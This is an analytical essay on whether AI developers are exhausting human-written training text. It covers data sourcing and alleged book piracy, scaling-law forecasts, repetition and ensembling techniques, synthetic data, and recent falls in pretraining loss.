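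Paywalls do not always keep articles out of a crawl. Some sites send the whole article and rely on code in the reader's browser to hide it from nonsubscribers. PPC Land explains that Common Crawl's software never runs that code, so it can save the full text. OpenAI says that it did not bypass paywalls and that it filtered the publishers' domains out of its Common Crawl data. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have filtered out articles that Common Crawl had saved.

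Books are the clearest case of text from outside the open web. In the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers say that OpenAI employees downloaded books from the pirate library LibGen in 2018 and again later, and that OpenAI renamed two collections from "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" to "Books1" and "Books2" in its paper on GPT-3. The public version of the filing blacks out the number of books. The lawyers also say that OpenAI does not dispute copying the plaintiffs' works but argues that the copying was fair use. The judge had not yet taken up the fair use question as of 11 November 2026, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

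The allegation seems to conflict with OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, which describes the company's models as "trained on publicly available data". The phrase may be literally true, since anyone could download a pirated book, but few readers would take it to include pirated books.

Microsoft AI excludes sites on the US government's list of notorious piracy markets, which includes LibGen, and gets its books and journals from publishers and other providers. Those books and journals come to 0.6 trillion unique tokens, about 2% of the corpus. Licensing is unlikely to supply most of a large corpus. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag argues that publicized licensing deals cover only a tiny fraction of the text that leading models need, and that no licensing market will emerge for trillions of tokens.

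## Whether the text has been used up

Microsoft AI's training run left trillions of tokens of clean text unused, so at least one developer had not run out of text. The best-known argument that the industry is running out comes from Ilya Sutskever's talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024.

### Sutskever's argument

"Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," Sutskever told the conference. In the passage transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he argued that computing power keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters of machines, but that the supply of data does not, because "we have but one internet". He called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said that the field had hit "peak data".

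The conclusion also needs a premise that Sutskever doesn't state in that passage, which is that developers need more text to make good use of more computing power. This comes from research on scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size and its training text. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token. In their 2022 work on Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues found that a fixed amount of computing produces the best model when there are about 20 training tokens for each parameter. Together these give:

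training tokens = √(20 × operations ÷ 6)

A hundredfold increase in computing calls for ten times as much text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by 3%. At those rates, the amount of text developers want would double each year, while the supply would barely grow.

This argument does not require models to have read everything. If a training run used 3% of the web's text and each year's run used twice as much as the last, the runs would reach 100% in about five years. The comparison with oil also allows for some text being unused, since oil production can peak while a lot of oil is still in the ground. Sutskever believes that existing data can still take AI further, according to the news report *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change*.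 A month later, Musk made the stronger claim that the text had already run out.

The unstated premise is the weakest. The 20-token rule describes how to use computing power efficiently when text is plentiful. A developer short of text can use the same computing power in other ways, such as training a larger model or training on the same text again.

### Epoch AI's forecast

Villalobos and colleagues used the argument to make a forecast with dates. They estimated future demand for text in two ways and gave both equal weight. First, they fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training datasets had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Second, they projected how much computing power developers would have and applied the formula above, which gives slower growth after about 2030.

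They then compared demand with the effective stock. Their median date for full use of the stock is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. By 2028, they expect the largest training run to take about 5 × 10^28 operations. The formula converts that into 408 trillion tokens, close to the 400 trillion they give for the effective stock that year.

"Full use" of the effective stock doesn't mean using all the text that exists, because the effective stock excludes low-quality text and counts repeated use of the same text. With the mid-range adjustments, a training run that fully used the stock would still leave out four-fifths of the indexed web's text and nearly all private text.

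The date also depends on how developers balance model size against text. Many train a smaller model on more text than the 20-token rule recommends, a practice called overtraining, because small models are cheaper to run. At five times the recommended ratio, or 100 tokens per parameter, a run with the same amount of computation needs about 2.2 (√5) times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would bring full use forward to 2027. At 100 times the recommended ratio, a run needs ten times as much text, and the date would have been 2025.

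A simple projection shows how quickly demand catches up. It starts from the 10 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues took as typical of the largest datasets in 2024, and assumes that the stock grows by 7% a year:

| Year | Largest run, growing 2.4 times a year (trillion tokens) | Effective stock (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 | 300 |
| 2025 | 24 | 321 |
| 2026 | 58 | 343 |
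| 2027 | 138 | 368 |
| 2028 | 332 | 393 |
| 2029 | 796 | 421 |

The disclosed figures for 2026 are lower than the projected 58 trillion tokens. Microsoft AI's run used 33.55 trillion, including its later phase, which is a little over half the projection. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion in 2024, so the token count grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year between the two. If the largest runs kept growing at that rate, they would reach the effective stock in about 2033, just after the forecast interval.

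But Microsoft AI's run was probably far from the largest. Its model has 35 billion parameters active for each token, and pretraining took about 6 × 10^24 operations. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates of about 5 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, eight times as much, and both models are more than two years older. Neither developer reported a dataset size, so the team used the 20-token rule to infer about 13 trillion tokens for each. A developer that overtrained would have used more.

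The largest runs could already be well above the trend. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) write that leading models are up to 100 times overtrained and suggest that such a model is trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens. They give no source for either figure. If the figures are right, some runs have already reached the forecast's range for the effective stock, though some of their training data may be code, repeated text or synthetic data.

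Villalobos and colleagues expect progress to continue after a training run uses all the available text. They calculate that, with text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, developers could still improve models by making them larger. The total improvement would match what a hundredfold increase in computing would bring if text were ample, and then the gains would level off.

Finding more human text would help less. Adding private posts and messages would delay full use by about a year and a half, and using them would seriously violate people's privacy. Paying ten million people to write, each typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year but cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

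### Some kinds of text are scarcer than others

A developer can run short of one kind of text while having plenty of another. Microsoft AI repeated its mathematics text 5.28 times on average but used only about half of its general web text. A training run 2.4 times as large, with the same mix and corpus, would repeat the mathematics text almost 13 times, far more than the limit of eight that the company set for any dataset.

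The unused web text would not fill that gap. Microsoft AI trained small models on different mixes of data and tested them on graduate-level physics. Models trained on more mathematics, scientific pages and PDFs tended to do better, while extra general web text made little difference.

Good text can also become less useful in a longer training run if it lacks variety. For an earlier model, Microsoft AI compared a mix with extra science text against one that was about half code, training a large model on about 20 trillion tokens of each. The model trained on the science-heavy mix was better at predicting held-out science text early in training, but the one trained on the code-heavy mix overtook it about halfway through. The developers suspect this happened because two sources of high-quality science text contained many near-copies. These sources made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mix and 0.3%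 of the other.

The leftover web text may still be useful. The training run had a fixed length, so each extra token of web text would have displaced a token of something else, and Microsoft AI chose the mix largely for coding and science. A developer who wanted a model to know more about local history might have chosen a different mix.

### Getting more from the same text

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. In 2023 experiments, Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating text and adding code could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. They also fitted a formula for the value of repeated text, in which each extra pass through the text helps less than the one before but never does harm.

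Kim and colleagues found that training on the same text too many times does harm a model. They trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing, and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it did not train on. With enough repetition the loss began to rise, because the models were memorizing their training text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen the loss rise, but left most of those runs out when fitting their formula.

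Kim and colleagues made two changes. They greatly strengthened weight decay, a penalty that pulls a model's parameters toward zero and so discourages memorization. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a method known as ensembling. For each recipe, they estimated the lowest loss it could reach with unlimited computing, and how much text the standard recipe would need to match it:

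| Recipe | Lowest loss (estimated) | Text the standard recipe would need |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with repetition | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

The 5.17-fold gain is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble the team trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and achieved a 3.75-fold gain. Using an ensemble takes a lot of computation because every model in it has to run. But the team also trained one small model partly on text generated by an eight-model ensemble, and that small model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

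The standard recipe in this comparison already repeats its text, so the gain is in addition to any benefit from repetition. At the growth rates in the projection above, a fivefold gain would delay full use of the stock by about two years. It is uncertain whether the gain would hold at that scale. Kim and colleagues found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but Microsoft AI's pretraining run was almost 19,000 times as long.

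Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a smaller gain in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. In addition to the normal training, they hid random tokens in the training text and had the model predict the next token anyway. Even with strong weight decay already in place, this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text, which amounts to roughly four months of delay at the same growth rates. They also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones, which is a problem for developers whose models are hundreds of times larger than the ones in these experiments.

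Selecting text better has probably helped more in practice. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. The newer datasets cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The datasets improved partly because they grew, from about 9 billion tokens in 2019, and partly because they were better filtered. Patel and Han point out that filtering a fixed collection can bring only limited gains.

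Researchers disagree about how strict the filtering should be. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which the best results came from keeping about 10% of the original web text, and using the rest seemed no better than repeating that 10%. Patel and Han think this may not apply to very large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering would also force developers to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, and Patel and Han cite evidence that a larger dataset of lower average quality works better. If they are right, more of the web is worth using than the forecast assumes, and developers will take longer to use it up.

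### Training on text that models write

Developers can also use models to make new text, for example by having them restate a web page as a textbook passage or write questions and answers about it. The amount of such synthetic data is hardly limited. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year.

The main objection is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output tend to lose the variety of the original human text. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare dialect. If a model learns this frequency perfectly and generates a thousand new documents, the chance that none mentions the dialect is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. In that case, a second model trained only on those documents would learn nothing about the dialect, and neither would any model trained only on the second one's output. Shumailov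 and colleagues showed in 2023 that repeated training of this kind makes the output more uniform and less realistic.

The usual reply to concerns about model collapse is that developers can keep the human text. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model did much better than the first, even though the generated text contained no facts from outside the original. Kim and colleagues suggest that the new model gained something like the benefit of ensembling, by combining what the first model had learned with what it learned itself. The experiment covers only one round of generation at a small scale, but it shows that collapse is avoidable.

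Synthetic data works best where a program can check it. A developer can generate many solutions to a mathematics problem or a programming task and keep only the correct ones. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, entirely on synthetic data. This helps because mathematics was the text that Microsoft AI had to repeat most. Checking an essay or a biography is much harder. Patel and Han say that the leading companies obviously use synthetic data widely, but did not test whether it can enlarge a corpus without making the model worse.

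If synthetic data works for general text, models could keep improving after useful human text ran out, so continued improvement would not show that any human text was left.

### The recent fall in pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published new evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The post gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own software that it had kept out of training. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

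Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and about 17% at the later one. A chart in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time.

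These figures are strong evidence that pretraining is still improving. Raschka (2026) reads them the same way in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, though he would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. They are much weaker evidence on whether developers have run out of text, because the chart doesn't show how much text each model trained on or where it came from. Larger models, better training methods, synthetic data and new human text could all lower the loss.

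The test also covers only code. A model can become much better at predicting code without any new prose, so we can't tell from the result whether useful prose is running short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the set of held-out code is small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison.

Mowshowitz also notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it fixed the problem it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power all at once. This explanation is simpler than a text shortage that OpenAI later overcame, and it would mean that text had little to do with either the flat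 stretch or the sudden improvement. A direct test would compare two models that differ only in how much human text they trained on, but OpenAI's chart contains no such pair.
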